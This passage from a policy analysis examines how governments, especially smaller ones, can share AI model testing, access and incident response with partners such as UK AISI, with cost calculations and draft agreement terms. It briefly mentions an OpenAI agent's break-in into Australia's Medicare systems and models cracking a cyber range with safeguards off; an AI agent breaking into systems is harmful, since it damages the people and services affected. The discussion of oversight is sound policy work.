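The findings about automated marking are more useful to a country considering whether to rely on someone else's scores. The two AI judges disagreed with human markers on 15 to 41 percent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually too lenient. For instance, they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so a Kenyan ministry that relied on the automated scores would have had some of the least reliable evidence in the test.

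### Who does what in a joint test?

Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the July 2025 test, translated and marked the Kiswahili material, and helped analyse the cybersecurity results. France tried a different way of prompting the AI judges, and South Korea varied the size and settings of the models. Singapore ran the main tests on fraud and leaks and led the analysis.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records the role of every member in all three tests. In each one, the institutes that led the test also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs in any of them. Canada is rich and has a strong research community, so a lack of money can't be the whole explanation. Both countries may have been happy to specialise, and the public reports may leave out work they did.

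Having one institute run the computers for ten is reasonable, because it saves money and Singapore's staff know their own software. But a country that has only translated the test and marked the answers may be unable to repeat it when its hospitals start buying a newer model. Members published the datasets and software for the February 2025 language test, so anyone who can pay for the computing can repeat it. For the July test, Adan and colleagues found no documented right for Kenya to rerun the tests or reuse the material, and they found no joint test published after July 2025.

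In July 2026 the network issued its first common guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), for outside testers who use existing question sets. The guidance separates consistent scoring from consistent prompting, which testers often confuse. Scoring should be the same for every model, because otherwise the results may only reflect differences between graders. Prompts can differ if testers want to find out the most a model can do, since a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly.

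The members have so far agreed how to do the easier kind of test. Their guidance leaves out attempts to break safeguards, tests of agents, studies of whether a model helps people do dangerous things, and the interpretation of results. A government worried about cyberattacks or biological weapons would care most about these. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says more guidance will follow, particularly on agents.

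### Agreements between two governments

Two governments can share material that neither would share with a larger group. For example, UK AISI and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 model together before its release in 2024. Such cooperation is easy to lose, as the reported White House request of September 2026 showed.

Britain has been looking for other partners. In April 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, named France, Germany and Canada as countries it would work with on AI security, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In October, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership that they had first signed in 2024. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* carries the announcement, which has three parts:

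- The two countries will work on compatible security standards, so that each can recognise practices that meet them.
- They will share more information, using the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) for sensitive reports.
- They will hold regular exchanges on new AI abilities and testing methods, and will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

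The announcement doesn't commit either side to share any particular test result, or to warn the other within a fixed time. Governments have been vague about this for years. At Britain's AI summit in November 2023, they declared an ambition to share evaluation results "where relevant", according to the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. More than two years later, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* still listed what testers should share among the open questions.

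*Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) offers a more practical way to decide which work to share, designed for UK AISI and the EU AI Office. The two bodies would jointly test models that are already on sale, recognise each other's results, and agree on what counts as an incident. Tests that need secret information or special access to a model would stay separate. This division is realistic, but partners would share most readily the work that each could have done alone with a subscription and enough staff. The smaller partner might never see a test of an unreleased model, which it can't replace with its own work.

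On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham said that he was "opening up the capabilities and expertise" of UK AISI to other countries. 10 Downing Street named no countries, budget or start date. The offer could mean training, tests on request, or access to results, which differ greatly in value and cost. If the institute lent a tenth of its roughly 100 technical staff, all the governments that asked would share about ten people. The institute would also need developers' permission to pass on what it has learned from their unreleased models. A receiving country should probably ask for something specific that takes little of the institute's staff time, such as help setting up one test that the country's own staff can then repeat.

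| Arrangement | Operating by the end of November 2026 | Promised |
|---|---|---|
| International network | Regular meetings, three joint tests and one guidance document | Guidance on testing agents |
| UK and Canada | A partnership since 2024, renewed in October | Compatible standards and more information-sharing; staff exchanges and coordinated tests "explored" |
| British offer to other countries | Nothing announced beyond the offer | UK AISI's expertise |
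| Manchester Compact | Nothing yet | A G20 agreement in November 2027 |

### What would the Manchester Compact add?

A G20 arrangement would mainly broaden membership. The G20 includes China, India, Brazil, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia as well as the United States, so both countries where the leading developers are based would take part. China's signature would matter especially to countries that use Chinese open-weight models, because the international network has no Chinese member.

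Burnham wants agreement on four principles. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should benefit, and dangerous capabilities should be kept from people who would misuse them. UK AISI is due to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami.

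The principle on incidents could help receiving countries most. If developers had been required to warn the governments of affected countries, Australia could have cited an agreed standard when OpenAI took four weeks to report its agent's break-in. But the announced principle refers to "governments and the public" without specifying which governments, so a developer could satisfy it by telling only the US government. The principle on independent checks doesn't specify whether foreign testers count. Burnham had been a little more explicit at the UN in September, when he spoke of global standards that would secure the transparency and access needed for resilience, according to diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas*.

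G20 agreements are political commitments that no court enforces. The leaders' summit is on 27 and 28 November 2027 (IBTimes UK, *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*), and Burnham accepts that the world can't wait until then to act (The Straits Times). Twenty governments with different interests may well settle for wording that requires little of them. Even weak wording on incident reports would give a small country something to cite when it negotiates with a developer.

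### Three ways to give foreign decisions legal force

Caputo and colleagues designed the Oxford Martin proposal in 2024 for a frontier AI bill that the British government was then preparing. The law would cover any company, British or foreign, whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the UK. Britain would normally rely on a credible foreign authority's assurances about a company, but could act directly in an emergency. Developers of open-weight models are harder to regulate, so Britain would offer them free evaluations and safety certificates to encourage them to take part.

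The British regulator might accept the EU AI Office's conclusion that a developer had assessed a model's risks properly, and spend its time on developers that no trusted authority had examined. If criminals then used the model to attack British hospitals, the regulator could step in without waiting for the EU.

The design suits a middle power because it saves effort and lets the country keep the final decision. Its weakness is that there are few assurances to rely on. Neither California nor UK AISI certifies models, and the AI Office's enforcement powers are only a few months old. Caputo and colleagues recognise that the approach needs an international system of evaluators and regulators, which no single country can build. Until that system exists, the British regulator would still do most of the work itself under a law like this.

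**Certifying jurisdictions.** Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, would build such a system and use trade to enforce it. Their proposal works like this:

1. States set up an international AI organisation and agree on minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI.
2. The organisation checks whether each country's government enforces those standards. It certifies the country and leaves individual companies to national regulators.
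3. Members ban imports of goods that rely on AI from an uncertified country anywhere in their supply chain.
4. Members can also stop exporting AI inputs, such as specialised chips, to uncertified countries. The organisation could make both kinds of restriction a condition of certification.

Aviation has a similar arrangement. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments oversee their airlines, and the United States restricts flights by airlines from countries whose oversight falls short of international standards. An AI organisation built this way would not need to hold every developer's secrets, because national regulators would still inspect developers. Governments would also have a reason to join, because those that stayed out would lose trade.

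The trade restrictions are also the main difficulty. Customs officers can easily identify a cargo of AI chips, but they can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a washing machine. Members would also have to be willing to restrict trade with a large economy. If the United States failed certification, Japan or Canada would be very unlikely to ban American goods that rely on American AI. If the United States joined, the restrictions would become much more credible, but the countries most at risk of failing would be poor ones with no frontier developers and too few officials to pass an audit. The organisation would need to pay for training in those countries, or set easier requirements for those that use AI but don't develop it.

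California's Senate Bill 53 lets developers follow federal rules instead of state ones, but only when reporting critical safety incidents. Developers must still publish safety frameworks and risk reports under the state law. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document for this purpose if its reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and if it is intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk.

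A developer that wants to use the federal route must declare this to the office. It then complies with California's reporting duty to the extent that it meets the federal standard. If it breaks the federal standard, it also breaks California law, even where the standard is only guidance at the federal level. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal document stops meeting the conditions.

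Other countries could copy much of California's clause. It sets a test of equivalence, keeps a penalty under state law, and requires the state to stop deferring if the federal government weakens its rules. But the federal rules don't have to require reports to California, so the state could lose the reports it now gets. A country that deferred to American or EU rules on the same terms might never hear about an accident in its own hospitals. It should accept the foreign reporting standard only if the developer sends it a copy of any report that concerns its people or systems.

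### What a reliance agreement should contain

Suppose the country of nine million wants to rely on UK AISI for cybersecurity tests. A friendly memorandum would be easy to sign but little help in a crisis. A workable agreement needs at least the following terms, with suggested time limits that are open to negotiation.

1. **Common test methods.** Both sides use the same scoring rules. Each report states the exact version of the model, which safeguards were on, how many attempts the testers made and how much computing they allowed. Before either side uses an AI judge in a new language, native speakers check a sample of its scores.
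2. **Access to the underlying results.** The smaller country gets the score for each task and the records of what the model did, as well as the summary. It may rerun the test, reuse the tasks and tools it helped to build, and publish its own findings. Adan and colleagues recommend similar rights for members of joint tests, with terms in writing that last several years.
3. **Notice periods.** Each side warns the other within 24 hours of learning about an incident or a test result that threatens the other's systems, gives details within 72 hours, and sends a full account within 30 days. The warning goes to a named duty officer who answers at night. Australia's experience with OpenAI's email shows why an ordinary inbox isn't enough.
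4. **Confidentiality.** The agreement sorts information into what anyone may read, what the partner government may read, and what only named people with security clearance may read. Canada's institute recommends openness about the purpose and methods of a test while withholding dangerous details, such as working jailbreaks or test questions on biological weapons. UK AISI must also write permission to share into its contracts with developers. Otherwise a developer could block each request as it came.
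5. **A right to dissent.** The smaller country can reach a different decision from the same evidence and explain why in public. It can also ask for a second test, and the larger partner must answer its technical questions within a set time. Neither side may treat a disagreement as a breach of the agreement.
6. **An exit plan.** The agreement lists the circumstances in which either side may suspend it. If a third government or a developer stops the sharing, the affected partner says so the same day. Each side gives six months' notice before leaving, and the smaller country keeps the results and tools it already has. Chatham House also recommends setting money aside and negotiating with alternative partners in advance.

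The right to dissent may be the hardest term of the agreement to use. A ministry with three technical staff will rarely contradict a hundred British specialists, and will usually be right not to. But it will know things they don't, such as which old software the national power company still runs. The agreement should make it easy to raise objections based on this local knowledge.

None of these terms requires the two countries to have the same law or the same view of acceptable risk. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that partners measure risk with similar methods but set their own limits. After both countries have read the same results, Britain might allow a model that the smaller country keeps out of its hospitals.

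### Who pays?

A published test result is free to every government, which weakens each one's reason to pay for the test. Suppose a test costs $500,000 and is worth $200,000 to each of ten countries. None of them would gain by paying for it alone, although it is worth $2 million to the ten together. If they split the bill, each pays $50,000 and gains $150,000 overall. But a country that doesn't contribute can still read the results and gain the full $200,000, as long as the other nine still fund the test.

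This free-riding currently does little harm in cybersecurity testing. Britain pays for the tests because it wants the results for itself, and it loses nothing when Slovenia reads the report. Free-riding is a problem for tests that no rich country needs, such as whether a model gives safe medical advice in Kiswahili, because nobody runs them if every country waits for another to pay.

Countries can contribute people and test materials instead of money. Kenya provided fraud tasks and Kiswahili speakers for the network's tests, which Singapore could not easily have supplied. A small country could offer doctors to mark medical answers, or a realistic copy of a regional power company's network. To avoid supplying labour without having any control, it could insist on leading the part of the test it knows best, including the scoring, as Adan and colleagues propose.

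Countries can also take cost-sharing too far. If ten governments rely on one test and the testers stopped each attempt too early, all ten will underestimate the danger. They should pay for a second team to repeat the most important tests, even though doing so looks wasteful.

### Secrecy

Some test results are too dangerous to publish, and governments will not share them equally. In May 2026 the American testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to test models before release. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that developers often give the centre versions with weaker safeguards or none, and that its staff can test them in classified settings. This is a sensible way to test for threats to national security, but the centre may then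 be unable to share the results with most of its partners in the network.

The Five Eyes partnership partly solves this for Britain, Canada and Australia. France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the EU are in the network but outside the Five Eyes, so they may get the same warning later or in vaguer terms. A country outside both groups may get no warning at all.

Testers can often give a useful warning without revealing how an attack works. If a model has found a weakness in widely used hospital software, other countries need to know only which versions are affected and how to protect them. Cybersecurity agencies already publish warnings of this kind. Biological risks are harder to warn about because even naming the problem may help an attacker, and a government can't protect its citizens by installing an update.

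### One government's permission

Pooling work protects countries when one institute loses its staff or makes a mistake, because the others can take over. It offers less protection if the US government tells American developers not to share a new model abroad, because every institute outside the United States loses access on the same day.

Suppose each of five institutes has a one in ten chance of losing access to a model in any month. If those chances were independent, all five would lose access together in about one month in 100,000. If one government decides for all of them, that would happen in about one month in ten. The real odds are unknown, but access to Mythos 5.1 followed the second pattern. Anthropic said that no organisation outside the United States had the model, so British, Canadian and Japanese testers could not have helped each other.

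Countries can reduce this risk, even without a developer of their own, by keeping a joint team working on open-weight models, including Chinese ones. No government can stop them testing a model they have already downloaded. The network has already used models with public weights in its 2024 test and in the language strand of its February 2025 test. The team would learn about a danger later than a laboratory with early access, but still in time to prepare for some attacks.

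The EU could also contribute its legal power, which UK AISI lacks, to demand access to models on its market. That power would be more useful to the other members if EU confidentiality rules allowed the AI Office to share what it learned. Members could also ask the US government for a fixed timetable under which it finishes reviewing a new model at least two weeks before release and partners can test the model in that time. The US would still go first and could refuse in an emergency, but its partners could plan and would know at once if it broke the agreement.

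## Which functions should a government keep, and how does concentration change the answer?

A government that shares some of its work still has to decide which of the six functions to fund itself. High cost and a reliable partner favour relying on someone else. Urgency, a need for local knowledge and the risk of serious harm from an error favour keeping a function at home, because a foreign body may not know the country's systems or put its needs first.

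The table lists testing twice because the answer differs between tests for general dangers, such as skill at hacking, and tests in the national language or on national systems.

| Function | Cost | Local knowledge | Urgency | Harm from error | Partner's reliability | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Low | Little for test methods, a lot for the risk limit | Low | Moderate, since a government can revise a text | Good, since published texts stay available | Copy the methods; set the limit at home |
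| Obtaining access | Low by contract, higher by law | Little | High before a launch | High, since testing depends on it | Poor, since one government can block it | Bargain with others; keep open-weight copies |
| Testing for general dangers | Very high | Little | High | High | Good work, uncertain supply | Rely, and repeat a few tests |
| Testing for national needs | Low to moderate | A lot | Moderate | High | Poor, since foreigners have little reason to do it | Keep |
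| Deciding | Low | A lot | Moderate | High in both directions | No partner can take responsibility | Keep |
| Enforcing | Moderate | A lot for local users | Moderate | Moderate | Mixed | Keep for local users; act with others against developers |
| Responding to incidents | Moderate to high | A lot | Very high | Very high | Poor at giving warnings | Keep, and secure developers' records by contract or law |

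Governments can easily borrow foreign standards because the technical part is much the same everywhere. For example, a rule on how many attempts testers should make works as well in Slovenia as in the UK. A government can set its own limit on acceptable risk separately, in a few pages.

Access is where a country achieves least by acting alone, so it should bargain with others and keep open-weight copies as a reserve.

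General testing is the easiest function to hand over, since few countries could keep up with it. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) describes a UK AISI test called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of an invented company doing commercially sensitive research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it, and a model solved it the first time it was used. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have both completed it, GPT-6.2 Astra in just over five hours. The network had no human defenders and the models ran without their usual safeguards, so the result doesn't show that they could do the same to a well-defended company. But once models can solve a test, it is little use for measuring how much better the next one is. UK AISI has the resources to build another, while a team of fifteen might have spent half a year's work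 on its only hard test.

Nobody abroad has much reason to run the tests for national needs, but the government doesn't have to employ all the testers itself. Cavanaugh and Camilleri expect some uses of AI in critical infrastructure to need "sovereign assurance" from domestic companies that meet a high standard. They suggest that UK AISI help write the requirements and that Britain's accreditation service certify the companies. A smaller country could copy this, but it might find only one or two qualified companies, and it should check that they don't depend on AI developers for business.

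Making a decision takes few resources, but a government can err in either direction. A ministry can harm patients by approving a bad medical model, or by spending a year refusing a good one where doctors are scarce. A foreign tester can estimate how often the model gives wrong advice, but to decide whether to approve it, the ministry has to know what advice patients would get without it.

Enforcement against hospitals and banks should stay national because foreign regulators have no authority over them. Ten countries acting on the same finding against a developer might change its plans, which one small country could not do alone.

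Incident response has become more urgent. Burnham said that Britain had more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times. One of them forced the work and pensions ministry to take services offline. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported that the authorities did not yet know who was behind it. AI-assisted attacks also recently targeted the Canadian government and the European Commission. A partner can advise after an attack like the one on the British ministry, but somebody with access to the ministry's computers has to restore them.

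Australia needs others to provide early warnings from abroad. On 9 October, Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). If those reports go only to Washington, they won't help Canberra unless an American official passes them on.

Brookings, approaching the question from industrial policy, proposes a similar division. Middle powers would pool work that needs scale, including testing, while each country would keep control over applications, deployment and language.

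### Does a national testing institute pay for itself?

Suppose a country already receives test results from a partner and is considering an institute of its own. A simplified calculation needs four quantities:

- **C** is the yearly cost of national testing.
- **H** is the avoidable harm in a year when no sound assessment arrives, meaning the harm that the country would have prevented if somebody had warned it.
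- **q** is the chance that the partner fails to provide a sound assessment in a given year.
- **r** is the chance that the national institute fails to do so.

Without the institute, the expected avoidable harm is qH a year. With it, the country lacks a sound assessment only if both testers fail. If their failures are independent, the chance of that is qr, and the expected harm falls to qrH. The institute therefore saves qH − qrH, and it pays for itself when

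C < q(1 − r)H

UK AISI's budget for 2025/26 gives C = £66 million. Nobody has measured the probabilities q and r, so for illustration let q = 0.2 and r = 0.1. The institute then saves 0.18H, which exceeds its budget only if H is more than about £367 million.

A year without a sound assessment would pass that threshold if it brought a 50% chance of one avoidable incident costing $1 billion (about £750 million). The threshold comes to roughly £5 per resident in Britain but £41 in a country of nine million. A testing institute costs about the same wherever it is, while the harm it can prevent grows with the population and the economy, so an institute that is well worth its cost in Britain can be too expensive for a small country.

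The least realistic assumption is that the national institute and the partner fail independently. Let s be the chance that the national institute fails in a year when the partner has failed. The saving is then q(1 − s)H. If the failures are independent, s equals r. If the national institute fails whenever the partner does, because both need the same permission, s is 1 and the saving is zero, however large H is.

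Most partners can fail for more than one reason. Suppose half of the partner's failures happen because Washington blocks access, which stops the national institute too. In the other half, the partner misses something or has other priorities, and the national institute also fails one time in ten. Then s, the share of the partner's failures in which the national institute also fails, is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55.

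A small team that tests only released and open-weight models does not need anyone's permission. It starts late and has less computing power, so suppose it provides a sound assessment in only half of the years when the partner fails.

| Testing body | C | s | Yearly saving | H must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full institute, independent failures | £66 million | 0.1 | 0.18H | £367 million |
| Full institute, half of the partner's failures shared | £66 million | 0.55 | 0.09H | £733 million |
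| Full institute, all failures shared | £66 million | 1 | 0 | It never pays |
| Small team, released and open-weight models | £5 million | 0.5 | 0.1H | £50 million |

The comparison slightly understates the full institute's value, because the institute could also turn to released models when it lost early access. If that worked half the time, its s would fall to 0.3 and it would save 0.14H. But it would cost £61 million more than the small team and save only 0.04H more, which is worthwhile only if H is above about £1.5 billion. A country should therefore usually build the small team first.

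The right value of q is hard to judge even for UK AISI, whose record is fairly public. Its reported loss of access in September lasted 17 days, or about 5 percent of a year. With q = 0.05, the threshold for an independent full institute would be almost £1.5 billion. The 5 percent figure may understate the problem, since the institute may never have received Mythos 5.1. A country with no testers also may not notice when its partner's assessment is wrong.

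The model treats each assessment as either sound or missing, although many are late or partly right. It assumes that somebody acts on every warning, so if hospitals ignore half of them, the real saving is half as large. It leaves out false alarms, which would count against the institute. It also leaves out some benefits of having testers, who advise ministers, train other officials and help negotiate with developers. Testers may even reduce q, because a partner will probably share more with a country that can offer results in return.

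### How the answer changes with concentration

*Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) uses the term "N-2 problem" for the idea that every state except the United States and China depends on one or both of them for AI. Other distributions are possible and would change the calculation. The values of q, s and C below are invented, so only the direction of the differences should carry over to real decisions.

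| Where the developers are | q | s | C | H must exceed | Receiving country's bargaining power | Testing workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in one country | 0.2 | 0.9 | £66 million | £3.3 billion | Weak, with no other supplier | Small |
| In several rival home states | 0.3 | 0.5 | £99 million | £660 million | Better, unless a rival demands exclusivity | Larger |
| Widely dispersed | 0.1 | 0.2 | £132 million | £1.65 billion | Strong, with many substitutes | Very large |
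| Anywhere, with strong open-weight models | 0.2 | 0.1 | £66 million | £367 million | Strong over supply, none over published copies | Large, with many modified versions |

If all developers were in the United States, one US government order could block every foreign tester, so a second testing institute would add little protection. Countries that use the models would also find it hard to threaten a ban, because their hospitals and companies would have no comparable model to switch to. They would benefit more from spending on incident response, local tests of released models, and negotiating a timetable for American reviews.

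**Rival home states** would make a partner less reliable in one respect, because a British or Japanese institute is unlikely to see an unreleased Chinese model. This raises q for a country that uses models from both sides. But no single government could shut off all the models that country uses, which lowers s. The country could also play the suppliers against each other, at least for a while. Tran notes that staying non-aligned has become harder because states depend on both powers for trade, technology and finance.

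Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026) report in *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* that the United Arab Emirates has already agreed to export controls and limits on Chinese collaboration in return for secure access to American computing. Singapore still works with both the United States and China. A tester that both countries trusted would be valuable. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think UK AISI could be an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower, but Britain's membership of the Five Eyes may make that hard for China to accept.

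If twenty developers were spread over fifteen countries, losing any one would matter little, and a regulator could refuse a model knowing that hospitals would buy another. But there would be too many models for one national institute to evaluate. UK AISI had evaluated a little over thirty by December 2025, after about two years, and it could not cover twenty developers who each released several a year. Some home regulators would also be weak, as Luxembourg's was with BCCI, and developers might move to those countries. A shared list of trusted home authorities, like the one Britain uses for medicines, would probably help more than a larger national institute.

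A national tester doesn't need permission to test strong open-weight models, so it can work even when its partner can't. The gap between open-weight and closed models is already narrowing. Britain's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had cyber abilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

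If the gap disappeared, criminals could download the strongest model on the same day as the testers. Total harm might rise while H, the part that a warning could prevent, fell. Governments would then benefit more from repairing their networks than from further testing. They also couldn't count on a continuing supply of capable models. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht asks whether Chinese companies would keep publishing them once other countries depended on them.

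The strongest closed models are currently mostly American, and many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. The value of s therefore depends on the danger. It is high if only the newest closed models have the dangerous ability, and much lower if a downloadable model already has it.

### Four kinds of country

| Function | EU | Britain | Canada or Australia | Small or low-income state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
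| Setting the standard | Write its own | Write its own, with common test methods | Adapt a foreign text and set its own limits | Adopt a foreign text and set limits for public services |
| Obtaining access | Use its legal powers | Negotiate, and add a legal right | Negotiate with partners | Use subscriptions, open-weight models and purchase terms |
| Testing for general dangers | Keep, in one central body | Keep | Specialise in one danger | Rely |
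| Testing for national needs | Leave to member states | Keep | Keep | Share with neighbours |
| Deciding | Centrally on sale, nationally on public use | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Enforcing | Act against developers centrally | Keep, and extend to developers | Keep, with a reporting duty for developers | Keep for local users |
| Responding to incidents | Member states, with EU coordination | Keep | Keep | A small duty team with outside help on contract |

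The EU can justify all six functions. A threshold of £367 million is less than £1 for each of its roughly 450 million residents, and the AI Office has legal powers that UK AISI lacks. Its main task is to keep 27 national institutes from repeating the same general tests, while leaving tests on hospitals and power grids to the member states that run them. Chatham House considers the EU the most developed example of countries pooling sovereignty over AI. But it adds that member states still depend overwhelmingly on American cloud companies and frontier models, and the AI Office can't prevent an American export order.

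Britain already has its testing institute, so it now has to decide what more money should buy. The institute's budget could rise by about £40 million a year if it spreads October's increase over three years. If all of that went on reducing the institute's own mistakes and r fell from 0.1 to 0.05, the extra saving would be 0.01H, assuming q stayed at 0.2 and failures were independent. H would have to exceed £4 billion to justify the spending. Extending the tests to harms the institute doesn't yet cover would probably be better value, as would a legal right of access, though such a right couldn't overcome an American prohibition.

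**Canada and Australia** could each justify a somewhat larger team than they have announced. With C at $10 million, q at 0.2 and s at 0.5, the threshold is $100 million, or about $2.40 per Canadian and $3.60 per Australian. Each could test for one general danger well enough that Britain would want the results, and rely on others for the rest.

Australia should put its planned reporting duty ahead of more pre-release testing, because that testing would probably not have prevented the Medicare break-in. Canada, which has cheap cooling and a domestic developer, may have more to gain from offering data centres in exchange for access.

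A small or low-income state should first hire a few people who can read foreign test results critically, write purchase conditions and give the ministry a second opinion on suppliers' claims. Song and colleagues warn that technology companies sell "sovereignty as a service", with local clouds and hardware that appear to give governments control but deepen their dependence. Few governments can avoid such contracts, because only 32 countries host AI-specific data centres and the other 160 or so use foreign infrastructure.

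If a country can't afford even a few specialists, a regional body could employ them. For example, Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda could share a test of the medical advice AI models give in Kiswahili. Each government would still need its own official to make the decision and a duty officer who can receive a warning at night, and a poor country should give up other posts before these two.

### Informed dependence and import deals

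Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends "informed dependence" to countries that align themselves with one of the superpowers. Under this approach, a government puts the terms into a formal agreement, works out what it is giving in exchange, monitors the risks and keeps the option to leave. It also keeps enough technical staff to evaluate the foreign systems it uses. For regulation, this means relying on others for general testing while making its own decisions and running some local tests. This is close to the result above for mid-sized and small countries.

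The idea leaves two practical questions open. The first is how many technical staff are enough, which the calculation can help answer if the government acknowledges how uncertain q and H are. The second is what the government would switch to if it used an exit clause. A clause that lets Canada switch from one American developer to another protects it against high prices, but not against an American export order.

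Chatham House describes hedging as an alternative and gives Japan as an example. Japan uses American cloud companies and frontier models, but also invests in Japanese-language models for government services. Hedging makes it easier for a country to leave a supplier, but staff have to make systems from several suppliers work together, and the United States, China and Europe may all become suspicious. A country with three AI specialists would struggle to hedge this way.

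Leicht starts from a different worry, that a country without the best AI will fall behind economically and lose to better-equipped attackers. He therefore gives priority to import deals, in which a government negotiates long-term access for its own agencies and sets guarantees for private buyers. An ordinary subscription is too weak, in his view, because the customer usually can't enforce the conditions of access. He separates three risks:

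1. **The supplier exploits its customers.** It raises prices or stops providing the full-strength model. The remedy is to make switching easy.
2. **The supplier restricts supply**, perhaps because it wants the computing power for its own training. A country can't stockpile AI as it can oil, so it needs computing from several places.
3. **Access stops completely.** A country can keep secure computers for national security work and support a less capable allied developer, such as Mistral, as a fallback.

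Countries need something to offer developers in return for access. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht suggested that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity, built within one to two years, would be a good basis for asking a developer for equal access. Few small countries could supply that. Song and colleagues suggest that governments combine and advertise their national demand. This is more realistic for a country without spare electricity, but a poor country's demand may still be too small to interest a developer.

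Import deals and national testing can help each other. A buyer that suspects it has received a weakened model can find out only by testing it. The import deal could also give the country's testers early access and require the developer to report incidents within a day. The country could get these terms more easily while the developer still wanted its land, power or business.

The ministry that negotiates access to a model should not also decide whether hospitals can use it, because it would have a conflict of interest. Officials who have spent a year securing access will be reluctant to hear that the model gives dangerous medical advice, and they may trade away safety terms for a larger supply.

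Leicht would put much less effort into influencing how developers train their models. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. A country that followed this advice would still need most of the functions marked "keep" in the table, because wider use of AI would give it more decisions to make and more systems to defend.

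An allied frontier model would give the most complete protection against a cut-off. Leicht told Tom Reed, a week after the June export directive, that this might cost $500 billion over four years. He expects the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. At $125 billion a year, the project would cost about 1,400 times as much as UK AISI does annually. It would also need some three million advanced Nvidia chips and, at first, American coding agents, and the US government could withhold both. Leicht thinks the project probably won't happen.

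*The Future's Not Set*, by the blogger guywj, proposes an earlier step, in which allies pool their control over scarce parts of the AI supply chain and use it to bargain for access. This would cost far less than building a new model, though it risks the American retaliation that Brookings warns about. Neither proposal removes the need for testing, because even an allied model could give bad medical advice or attack the wrong network.

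### Where values decide

Better evidence would narrow the estimates of q and H, but it can't settle what belongs in H. The calculation adds financial losses, deaths and breaches of privacy together in pounds, so somebody has to choose how much each counts. Two governments could accept the same forecast of a model's errors and still value the resulting harms differently.

They could also differ over how to weigh rare disasters. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a £100 billion catastrophe has an expected cost of £100 million, well below the £367 million threshold. A government might still pay for an institute to reduce that chance, just as people buy insurance that costs more than they expect to claim. Another government whose hospitals urgently need money might reasonably spend it there.

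Some countries value independence for its own sake. Chatham House reports that South Korea's lead AI strategist wants control over every part of the technology and freedom from the "neo-imperialism" of the US-China AI race. A voter who agrees may accept a national institute whose estimated benefits never cover its cost. Ministers should then defend the institute on grounds of independence, without exaggerating the harm it will prevent.

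Political content is even harder to leave to a foreign assessor. A model that frankly answers questions about a ruling party may pass a safety test in one country and fail in another. Governments can share tests of whether a model helps make anthrax without agreeing about free speech, but a government that accepts another country's verdict that a model is "safe" might also be accepting that country's view of what citizens should read.

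Finally, a government has to choose whose harm to count. Britain has little reason to test AI medical advice in Kiswahili if it counts only harm to its own residents, but the test could be among the best uses of UK AISI's money if Britain also gives some weight to patients in Kenya.
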